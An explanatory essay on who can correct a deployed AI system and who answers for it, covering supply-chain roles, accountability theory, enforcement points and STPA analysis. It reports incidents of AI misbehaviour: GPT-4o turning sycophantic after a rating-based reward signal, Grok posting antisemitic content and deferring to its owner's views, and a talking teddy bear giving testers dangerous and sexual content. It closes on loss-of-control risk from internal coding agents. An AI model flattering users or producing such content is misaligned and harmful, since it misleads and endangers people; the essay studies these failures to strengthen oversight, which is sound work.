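# Who can correct a deployed AI system, and who answers for it

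## The parties to an AI deployment and what accountability means

When a deployed AI system does harm, one organisation often has to answer for it and a different one has to stop it. One company may train the model, a second build a product on it and a third offer the product to the public, frequently on a fourth company's computers. An organisation is accountable if it must explain what the system did and face the consequences, whether or not it can change the system.

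An invented but ordinary case shows the difference. A household-goods retailer has a chat assistant on its website. A customer asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the assistant recommends bleach followed by an acidic descaler. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and the customer's flatmate ends up in hospital. The retailer bought the assistant from a small software firm, which had built it on a large AI company's language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply). The model runs in a cloud company's data centre. The flatmate complains to the retailer, whose name is on the website. The retailer can take the assistant down, losing its useful functions too, but has no way to make the model less likely to recommend the mixture.

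### Who is in the chain

| Party | In the drain case | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI company that trained the model | The model's general limits and known failures; little about drains or this retailer | The model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output) |
| Integrator | The software firm | How it adapted the model; little about the training | The assistant's standing instructions, its data sources and filters, the choice of model |
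| Operator | The retailer | Its goods, its customers and their complaints | Its own product information, any settings the integrator offers, whether the assistant stays on the site |
| Host | The cloud company | Which accounts use its machines, and how much | Whether the model runs on those machines |
| User | The customer | The question and the answer | What to ask, and whether to follow the advice |
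| Affected person | The flatmate | The injury | Nothing in the system |

One firm can have several of these roles. An AI company that offers its own chatbot to the public from its own servers is developer, integrator, operator and host at once. The developer's ability to correct a model also depends on how the model is supplied. If the software firm uses a hosted model, which runs on servers under the supplier's control, the developer can replace it for everyone overnight. If the firm has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can publish a better version but cannot change the copy already in use.

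Knowledge of the risks is spread just as unevenly. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not the uses that customers will find for them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less capable technically, yet they do their work in the setting where the harm occurs. (Their paper, which Microsoft funded, calls the integrator a "deployer"; the EU's AI Act gives that name to the operator.)

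Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a warning may never reach the firm at the end of the chain, and each could apply to the drain case. The AI company may have seen its model mishandle questions about chemicals and kept the finding confidential. It may never have noticed the problem. Or the model may have failed to warn against the mixture only because the software firm had instructed it to recommend two products from the catalogue in every answer. In that case, the retailer's customers would have been the first to encounter the failure.

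### Answering, paying and correcting

Many writers on algorithms borrow their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to test. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist.

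Consequences must be possible, but they need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still expose a failure to a parliament that can apply pressure. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely volunteering information, so he does not count transparency as accountability. Posting a frank apology on its website shows that the retailer is open, but does not by itself make it accountable. The retailer is accountable if a consumer regulator can demand the chat logs, ask why nobody tested the assistant on cleaning products and impose a fine.

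Compensation is narrower than accountability. Bovens lists civil remedies among the consequences an actor may face, so a payment to the flatmate can result from an accountability process. But an insurer can also settle the claim without anyone explaining what happened. The payment doesn't itself correct the assistant, which may give the next customer the same advice.

Correction means a change that stops the behaviour or makes it rarer, and it can happen without accountability. For example, the AI company could release a scheduled new version of its model that no longer gives the dangerous advice, without ever hearing of the flatmate. Bovens similarly distinguishes accountability from control. Control includes every means of directing conduct, such as orders and financial incentives that work in advance, and calling someone to account afterwards is only one of them.

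Accountability sometimes leads to correction. Some forums that judge an actor's conduct can also block or amend its decisions, and actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust beforehand. But an order to change an AI system achieves little unless it reaches a party that can make the change.

### Many hands

Finding the right party was already difficult before AI. Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual answers were to blame whoever was at the top or to blame everyone collectively. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what part each person played.

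In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because if it cleared one person it would clear all the others, and nobody would be responsible. The software firm in the drain case might well offer that excuse, since any of its rivals could have built the same assistant on the same model.

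A standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the causes, including software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these failings alone might not have been fatal, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame a single person.

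Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computer systems are the work of many hands, at several levels. No one in a software company makes every decision, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and sometimes the hardware is at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) updates the argument. Machine learning adds another layer, because a firm may start from a model that is already the work of many hands elsewhere. The model's makers design it for general use, while the firm adopting it has one use in mind. If nobody has said clearly what the model is fit for, some of the blame for a failure may belong to its makers.

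*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) adds that the makers of AI services often stay involved after release. In the mid-1990s, a software vendor typically sold a disk and relied on the licence to protect its interests afterwards. An AI supplier today can keep the model on its own infrastructure and let customers send requests to it, commonly under a contract that lets the supplier alter or withdraw the service at will. Control therefore stays split between firms after release, and a change by one firm can alter how another firm's product behaves.

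These firms also see little of one another. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of a firm's view its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing of the links beyond. The retailer knows the software firm and may know whose model it uses. The AI company sees requests from the software firm's account and may have no idea that a shop selling bleach lies behind them. Assessing the risk properly would take knowledge of both the model and its use, and often nobody has both. (The authors reason from the way cloud services and contracts work, not from a survey of firms, so the "step or two" is best read as a rule of thumb.)

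How serious this is depends partly on whether anyone can trace a failure to its source. A review of the paper on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell says it may be impossible to tell which firm, or combination of firms, caused a given output. Cooper and colleagues think people can address the technical challenge of tracing harms through borrowed models. The disagreement matters a good deal for blame and compensation but less for correction, because a firm can often stop a behaviour without knowing where it came from. A filter that catches advice to mix bleach with acid works equally well whether the fault began in the training data or in the software firm's instructions.

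### Formal and operational responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about AI often switch between them. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four: a party may have helped to cause an event, may have duties that come with a role, may be liable to a legal sanction, or may be morally responsible. Formal responsibility, the duty to answer for an outcome under a law, a contract or a job description, covers role duties and legal liability.

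A party has operational responsibility when it has the access, information, authority and time to change the outcome. This is closest to causal responsibility, but differs because a party that did nothing to cause a problem may still be able to end it. The cloud company had no part in the advice about the drain, but it could shut the model off, though doing so would also cut off every other customer who relies on it.

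Suppose that consumer law and the retailer's own terms of sale make the retailer answer for what its assistant tells customers. The retailer, as operator, then has formal responsibility, but the software firm and the AI company have most of the operational responsibility for this particular behaviour. The retailer can only switch the assistant off or ask the software firm for help. The software firm could add a filter, perhaps within hours, though its contract may promise the retailer only that the service will stay available. The AI company could retrain the model, which would also protect the customers of every other shop that uses it, but as Cobbe and colleagues observe, suppliers of AI services disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their use.

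Who can fix the assistant depends on the fault. If it misquotes the returns policy because the retailer uploaded last year's version, the retailer can fix it alone in a few minutes. Operational responsibility therefore has to be assigned for each behaviour rather than once for the whole system.

European data protection law provides an example of the mismatch. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the customer of an AI service will probably count as the "controller", which carries the main duties, and the supplier as a "processor", which only follows instructions. Yet the customer may be a small company with no AI expertise, no access to the supplier's systems and a contract it can't negotiate. The EU's highest court has consistently looked at who actually has control, whatever the contract says, but it takes a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation to establish that.

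The same thing happens inside organisations. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a hypothetical therapist who oversees several AI systems giving advice at once and takes over only when one of them produces an output on a list of warning signs. The therapist is to blame if something goes wrong, but has little real power over what the systems say. This job is badly designed by the standard of Porter and colleagues, who hold that people should be assigned only roles they can perform in practice. Their own example of a role that fails this standard is that of a person expected to take over a self-driving car instantaneously.

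Thompson also noticed that the people who know about a defect may not be the people who can fix it, though he adds that those who could fix it usually should have known. In the drain case, the retailer has the complaint and the AI company has the model's weights, so neither can correct the model until the complaint reaches someone who can act on it.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think no one can justly be held responsible for what certain machines do. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible while the machine behaves as specified, and the maker is responsible when it does not. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because it changes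 its own rules as it runs. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. When an accident is nobody's fault, societies tend to share the cost through taxes and insurance, but Matthias feared that the growing use of learning machines would undermine the basis of legal liability.

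An obvious reply is that somebody still chose to install the lift. Reed and colleagues consider a version of this reply, in which using an AI system is like appointing an agent or picking up a tool. They find it only partly successful, because the law does not make people answer for every failure of their agents and tools. Whether people must answer for a failure depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that some philosophers deny that such gaps exist or that they call for any response.

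The reply looks strong for a case like the drain. Thompson requires an executive to have foreseen only that mistakes of that kind were likely, not the particular mistake. A shop that sells bleach and offers the public a chatbot can expect questions about what to mix with bleach. Even Matthias allows that a lift maker might have to answer for selling a lift without proper warning of its dangers.

The gap is also widest before anything has gone wrong. After a first bad answer, people can prevent another even if nobody predicted the first. Thompson argues that once a harmful effect of an organisation's design is visible, people with the knowledge and power to change the design may be responsible for the harm that follows if they don't.

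## The points at which a deployed system can be changed or stopped

An enforcement point is a place in an AI system or its supply chain where someone can block, alter or stop what the system does. A product such as the retailer's chat assistant has up to nine, from the training of the model to the app store that distributes the product. Different firms control these points. The points also differ in how quickly a change takes effect and how many other products it affects, so the quickest repair often does not remove the fault.

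### From training to the app store

The most fundamental change to a deployed system is a change to the model's weights. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it updates the models behind ChatGPT. Its staff take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Only the developer can do this to a hosted model, though Cobbe and colleagues note that some suppliers give customers tools for making a tailored version. The work is slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A new model affects every product that adopts it, and may bring unwanted changes because the reward signals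 interact. Retraining does not fix faults outside the model, such as the out-of-date returns policy that the retailer uploaded.

Developers often keep several versions of a model in service. The developer chooses which version all users of its own chatbot get. An integrator that buys access can normally pick a version from the supplier's list and keep using it until the supplier retires it. Going back to an earlier version takes a change of settings in a small product, but for ChatGPT it took about a day. Going back removes a fault introduced by the latest update, but not one that all the versions share, and it also brings back the older version's weaknesses.

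The supplier of a hosted model can also put filters around it. These are separate programs, often smaller models called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block those that break the rules. The supplier can tighten a filter within hours or days, for all its customers or only some, without changing the model's weights, and can loosen it if it blocks too much. But the supplier often lacks the context to judge what should be blocked. A frank answer about sex may suit an adult but not a child, and a request may not reveal that it came through a stuffed toy.

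If filtering fails, the supplier can close the customer's account. Software that uses a hosted model identifies itself with a key, which is in effect a long password. Once the supplier cancels the key, every product that uses it loses access to the model. The supplier can restore access just as easily. Closing an account ends the useful functions along with the harmful ones, and it doesn't improve the model. It also works only if the customer can't open another account, and Cobbe and colleagues report that suppliers typically do little, if anything, to check who their customers are or what they intend.

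The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the product's software sends to the model before each conversation. The integrator usually writes it. In the drain case, the software firm could add an instruction never to recommend mixing cleaning products. The new text takes effect almost at once, applies only to that product, and takes a minute to undo. But it doesn't change the model's training, and the model may not follow it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes the same point about agents, which are AI systems that take actions through other software, noting that a warning in the prompt removes none of an agent's capabilities.

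An integrator knows what the product is for and can add its own filters. The software firm could block any answer that mentions bleach and acid together, though this would also block some correct warnings against mixing them. It could also limit the product's design. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested talking toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. One toy, a robot called Miko 3, kept almost no memory from one question to the next. That may have made it less engaging, but it left fewer ways for a conversation to drift towards unsuitable subjects. An integrator can make changes like these in hours or days, but they protect only one product and miss whatever their designer didn't think of.

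For an agent, the permissions and credentials that connect it to other systems matter more than the wording of its prompt. The operator generally issues them and can cut an agent off from a payment system or a database within minutes, without the developer's help. An approval step, where a person must agree before an action goes ahead, is a similar control if a refusal stops the action. Cutting the agent off cannot reverse a payment or restore a deleted file. Jarmak describes a database incident in which one failure could affect both the main data and the recovery copy, a good reason to keep backups behind credentials the agent doesn't have. These controls don't prevent bad advice, because an assistant needs no permissions to give it.

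Users can switch the system off or change whatever settings the product offers, which takes effect immediately but only for that user. Two of the three toys that Murray and colleagues tested fully had an age setting, but Miko 3, with the age set to five, still told the testers where to find matches. Users must also notice a problem before they can switch anything off, and in the drain case the injured flatmate was not the user.

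Finally, a cloud company can shut down the machines on which a model or an application runs, and an app store can remove the app. Both can act within hours and reverse the decision later. Cobbe and colleagues point out that Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to models, both their own and other developers'. But a host that only rents out machines cannot correct one behaviour and leave the rest running. A removed app usually stays on the phones that already have it, and a business can move to another host.

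The list omits automated monitors because an alarm doesn't change or stop the system until a person or program acts at one of these points. The speeds below are rough and exclude the time taken to decide to act.

| Enforcement point | Who holds it | Speed | Reach | Reversible? | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training | Developer | Weeks to months | Every product that adopts the new model | Only by returning to a saved version | Faults in prompts, data or tools |
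| Model version | Developer, or integrator within the supplier's list | Minutes to about a day | One product, or all users of the developer's own service | Yes, while the other version is available | Faults that all versions share |
| Supplier's filters | Supplier of the hosted model | Hours to days | All customers or selected ones | Yes | Harm that depends on a setting the supplier cannot see |
| Account access | Supplier of the hosted model | Minutes | All of one customer's products | Yes | The model itself; a customer that signs up again or goes elsewhere |
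| System prompt | Integrator | Minutes | One product | Yes | What the model learned in training |
| Integrator's filters and design limits | Integrator | Hours to days | One product | Yes | Cases the designer did not foresee |
| Tool permissions and credentials | Usually the operator | Minutes | One agent, or all agents in one workplace | Access yes, past actions no | Bad advice; damage already done |
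| User's controls | User | Immediate | One user | Yes | Problems the user misses; everyone else's copy |
| Cloud hosts and app stores | Host or store | Hours | Whatever the customer runs or distributes there | Yes | A single behaviour; copies elsewhere |

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

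OpenAI traced the fault to training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

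OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, after watching the model in use over the weekend. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, published a comparison of the old and new texts. The old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, at first blamed the old prompt, but OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about vibes was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. A prompt change can therefore suppress a fault that the old prompt did not cause, so the fact that a change works is poor evidence of where the fault began.

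On the Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt change had reduced much of the harm overnight, but the weights that produced the flattery were still in use. The rollback removed those weights from service, along with any improvements the update had made. OpenAI still had to revise its training to get a better model, and it promised to add sycophancy to its release tests.

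OpenAI, which was the developer, integrator and operator of ChatGPT, did all this within about two days of recognising the problem. A firm that had built a product on another company's sycophantic model could have rewritten its own prompt, and perhaps switched to an older version of the model if the supplier still offered one.

### Grok, May to July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the same advantage with its chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on Musk's social network X. (Grok's image editing became a matter for regulators in 2026.) Its prompt caused trouble as quickly as it cured it. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt without authorisation, and Grok began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI restored the previous text, as The Decoder (2025) reported, having blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February. In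 a statement carried by VentureBeat, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts from then on so that the public could review every change.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that some media information was biased. Users soon noticed a shift to the right, and Fortune (2025) described an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Grok then posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

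xAI responded at several points at once. On Tuesday 8 July it removed the "politically incorrect" instruction, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and said that it was deleting posts and had acted to block hate speech before it reached X. That evening it froze Grok's account on X, though users could still talk to the chatbot in private, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* noted.

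Grok's account returned on 12 July with an apology and a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement that a code update late on 7 July had brought back discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One instruction, Dataconomy reported, was to "reflect the tone and context of the post" Grok was answering, so an extremist post could draw an extremist reply. xAI removed the old code. If xAI's explanation is right, outsiders reading the published prompt might have missed the fault, because other software was adding instructions to the model's input.

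Musk thought the problem lay in Grok's underlying model, not only its system prompt. In a post that Maginative reproduced, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He hoped the next model would be better. Tests by *The New York Times* partly support him. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's updates, mostly simple prompt edits, had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, but its answers on social topics such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

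Meanwhile xAI had released a new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the old name, "MechaHitler", from a meme. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's announcement on 15 July that it had adjusted the prompts to deal with both behaviours. xAI regarded the prompt change as a stopgap for at least the second, adding that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reported.

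### FoloToy, November 2025

OpenAI and xAI were repairing their own chatbots, but FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a talking teddy bear that used another company's model. The $99 bear, Kumma, ran on GPT-4o unless the buyer chose a different model through a web page. OpenAI was the developer, and FoloToy was the integrator and operator.

It was an outside group that exposed the fault. Murray and colleagues published their tests on 13 November 2025. Kumma had told them where to find knives, pills and matches. In longer conversations, some lasting up to an hour, it described sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the testers had not mentioned. With a model from the French company Mistral selected instead, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. (The testers were adults, sometimes persistent ones, and they conceded that a child was unlikely to put the questions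 in the same way.)

OpenAI's rules already required customers to keep minors safe. The company told PIRG that it offered tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its service for violations. But Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that FoloToy told PIRG it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters. Whatever checks were in place did not stop Kumma's inappropriate answers.

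Both firms acted quickly after the report came out. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reported that by 14 November OpenAI had told PIRG it had suspended FoloToy. FoloToy first promised to withdraw Kumma and then, Futurism reported, suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit. Halting sales did not change the bears already sold, but OpenAI's suspension should have cut them off from GPT-4o, though not from Mistral's model.

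On 24 November, FoloToy announced that it was selling the toys again after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement", and said it had strengthened its moderation and deployed new safety rules. Outsiders could not tell which model Kumma now used. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found that FoloToy's web portal offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 and took this as a sign that the suspension was over. Gizmodo found a statement on the company's website that its toys ran on GPT-4o. A few days later the website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail, *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025).

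When PIRG returned to the subject in March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, and OpenAI said that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy's claim could be false, or that the company could have opened an account under another name or be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models. A new account would not have been hard to get. When PIRG's researchers signed up as developers, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about their plans, while Anthropic asked questions that included whether the product was for minors. On three of the platforms, the researchers built a simulated AI teddy bear in under 15 minutes.

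Suspending FoloToy also did not affect other toys. In December 2025, PIRG reported similar conversations with a talking rabbit from Alilo, which was supposed to run on a smaller version of GPT-4o. The rabbit took about twenty minutes to reach sexual topics, compared with ten for Kumma.

### When the weights are public

If FoloToy did turn to an open-weight model, OpenAI's ban could not stop it from using that model, though OpenAI could still truthfully say that the company had no access to its service. A developer has no account to close and no traffic to filter when someone runs a downloaded copy, so it no longer controls the first four points in the table for that copy.

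The other points remain. The integrator still writes the system prompt and can add filters, the operator controls the tool permissions, and users have an off switch. A cloud company can stop a copy that runs on its machines, but not one that runs on a firm's own computers. The integrator can also train the model further, which only the developer could do before, and so remove a fault from its own copy without waiting for anyone. Other people can train the safeguards out in the same way.

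Many firms prefer to use an open-weight model through a hosting service. The host can then close accounts, add filters and change the version it offers, much as a developer can with a model it hosts itself. A regulator or customer who wants such a product stopped would do better to write to the host than to the developer.

When a developer releases a corrected version of an open-weight model, each firm using the old one has to replace its own copy, and the developer usually doesn't know who those firms are. Each firm has to learn of the new version, download it, test it with its own prompt and tools, and put it into service, and some will choose not to change a product that works. Firms that trained the old model further must also repeat that training on the new version. The developer can delete the old files from its own site or ask a distribution site such as Hugging Face to remove them,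 which prevents some new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. It can also threaten to sue under the licence any firms it can identify.

If OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o as an open-weight model, its Sunday prompt change and Monday rollback would still have protected ChatGPT users, but firms running their own copies would have received, at best, a warning and a link to another download. However, a firm with its own copy of the earlier version would have avoided the bad update unless it chose to install it.

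### A narrow fast fix or a broad slow one

Most of the fast ways to change a system are narrow in effect. Retraining has the broadest effect but is the slowest. Rollback is both fast and broad, but it helps only if the fault is recent and the earlier version is acceptable. When people are getting hurt, it is usually sensible to make a quick change to limit the damage and then a slower one to remove the cause, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The software firm in the drain case should add its filter today and tell the AI company what happened.

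Whether the broad fix should follow depends on where the behaviour does harm. Flattery that feeds a user's anger is harmful in almost any product, so the developer should correct it in the model. Explicit talk about sex is a fault in a teddy bear but may be appropriate in a health service for adults. A narrow fix to the teddy bear is the better permanent one, because changing the model could damage products that had nothing wrong with them. However, after a narrow fix, complaints may stop, which would remove the pressure on the developer to deal with a fault that other products share.

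A quick fix may also move the fault instead of removing it. The clearest sign is that the same output returns by a different route, as "MechaHitler" did through a web search. Another is that the system develops the opposite fault. Musk complained that it was surprisingly hard to keep Grok from being either too "woke" or "mechahitler". A prompt that keeps gaining special instructions for particular questions is also a warning, since each addition deals with a case somebody has already noticed.

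Short tests can easily miss a fault that has moved to later in a conversation. Early on, Kumma tended to give a little information about a mature topic and then change the subject, and its worst answers came later. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Repeating the original question once after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone.

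It also matters whether testers examine the whole product or only one part of it. Jarmak's review of coding agents found that improvements measured at one layer often fail to carry through to the finished task. Similarly, a safer model may not make a toy safer if the prompt, the filters or the buyer's choice of model can undo the gain. PIRG's researchers bought the toys and talked to them, which is slower than reading a supplier's test results but tests every layer together.

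## How to test which layer can correct a given behaviour

An organisation can hold an enforcement point and still be unable to use it. The manager with access to the off switch may never hear about the fault, may need permission from someone who is away, or may not know that the switch doesn't affect the faulty part of the system. Engineers who study accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and spacecraft have listed the conditions needed to control a process. With two additions, their list makes a good test of an AI deployment.

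### What control requires

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she sets out four conditions for controlling any process. The controller, which may be a thermostat, a pilot or a government agency, must have a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. For a person, having a model means understanding the process well enough to predict what an action will do. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management, give almost the same list but call the goal a "preference function".

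Many accidents happen because whoever or whatever controls a system is wrong about its state, while everything else works. The software on the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, misread sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut off the descent engines. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port believing the doors to the car deck were shut. An AI company can make the same kind of mistake by rewriting a prompt to fix a fault that comes from training.

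Leveson's four conditions suit a machine better than an organisation, where a person may have the right password but no permission to use it. Jarmak therefore treats authority, access, tools and time as separate requirements for anyone an organisation holds accountable. An engineer may have permission to cancel a software release but no access to the records that would show why it needs cancelling. A command to undo a change may exist, but the system may do something irreversible before anyone has looked at the evidence. Adding authority and time to Leveson's conditions gives six questions.

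| Condition | Question | Sign of a pass | Sign of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Does somebody's job include stopping this behaviour, even at a cost to other aims? | A named person may give up sales or speed to stop it | Everyone agrees that it matters, and nobody's targets mention it |
| Means of acting | What can this person change that would stop it? | They can point to the setting and have used it before | Their only option is to write to another company |
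| Observation | How will they learn that it has happened, and later that it has stopped? | Complaints and logs reach them within a known time, before and after the change | They first hear of it from a journalist |
| Model | Do they know why it happens? | They can reproduce the fault and predict what a change will do | The change works on the reported case and nobody can explain why |
| Authority | May they act without asking? | A written rule lets them act at once, including at night | They need approval from someone who would lose by giving it |
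| Time | Can they finish before the harm is done? | A timed drill shows that they can | The payment clears before the alert arrives |

The answers depend on the correction as well as the behaviour. In the drain case, the retailer may pass all six tests for taking the assistant off its website. But it lacks the means to make the correction it would prefer, which is to have the assistant still answer questions about cleaning but never recommend a dangerous mixture. Stopping a system also takes much less understanding than repairing it.

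Several parties can pass the test together. If the retailer sees the complaints and the software firm can write the filter, the two can correct the assistant. The channel between them then needs testing as much as either firm does.

### Tracing a failure step by step

Leveson's wider theory of accidents is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson argues that safety belongs to the whole system, whereas older methods look for the part that broke. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI. A system is safe within certain limits, and harm becomes possible when controllers at various levels don't keep it there. An AI model can work exactly as its developer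 trained it to and still contribute to an accident.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns the theory into a procedure, which Leveson and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook*. Here is how it applies to the drain case.

1. Name the loss. Here it is an injury to a customer, or to someone nearby, from following the assistant's advice. The analyst then names the hazard, a state of the system that could lead to the loss, and turns it round into a rule. The assistant must not recommend mixtures that give off toxic gas, and if it does, somebody must be able to stop it.
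2. Draw the control structure, a map of who can act on whom. Arrows pointing down stand for control, such as training, prompts, filters and contracts. Arrows pointing up stand for feedback, such as logs and complaints. In the drain case, the arrow up from the customer ends in the retailer's inbox, which is already a finding.
3. List the control actions. The AI company can retrain the model, the software firm can add a filter, and the retailer can take the assistant down.
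4. Ask how each action could be unsafe. The software firm might never add the filter. It might add a bad one that also blocks warnings against mixing bleach with acid. It might add a good one after a second customer has gone to hospital. Or it might stop too soon, by dropping the filter when it redesigns the product.
5. Trace why. Perhaps the firm had the right information and made a poor decision, or the complaint arrived late, garbled or not at all. The firm may have written the filter but failed to install it on the live site. The last possibility is that the correction arrived and the system didn't respond as expected, as when a model disregards a new line in its prompt.

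The last step matters most for finding the right layer, because each answer calls for a different repair. A poor decision suggests a problem with someone's goals or training, and a missing complaint suggests a problem with the reporting channel. If the model doesn't follow its prompt, the firm needs to enforce the rule somewhere other than the prompt.

STPA lists things that could go wrong without estimating their likelihood. Two analysts working from the same documents may draw different maps. The method is most useful for finding missing control or feedback links that everyone assumed existed.

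### A welfare office and an AI company

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, found a doubtful arrow of this kind in a Dutch city. Caseworkers there decide who qualifies for welfare benefits with help from Avola, a contractor-built program that applies written legal rules. The city states in a public register of algorithms that a caseworker makes the final decision, that citizens can complain and that it has carried out risk assessments.

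The study had eight participants: four city staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil-society groups. Six of them annotated a map of how the city controls Avola. The researchers used the results for an STPA and concluded that the register alone would not have revealed the hazards they identified.

The city passes a complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, and a participant from a civil-society group could not tell from the register what happened after that. The researchers obtained the city's unpublished assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, which showed that the contractor received incident reports but nobody was tracking error rates. When asked about error metrics, the city had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Caseworkers might therefore settle complaints one at a time for years without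 anyone noticing that they had a common cause. Nobody would then request a change to the program, and the contractor, the only party able to correct it, would have no reason to.

This scenario is hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues did not find that it had happened. They did not interview the contractor, which may have had a rigorous evaluation method that the city failed to write down. But the assessment is enough to show that the city fails on observation, because an organisation that doesn't count errors cannot tell whether a correction has reduced them.

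Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied the other end of the supply chain, where AI companies use their own coding agents internally. They had no inside access, so they modelled a typical company from the relevant laws and the published safety policies and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For each control action, they recorded who takes it, what it acts on and what feedback that person gets.

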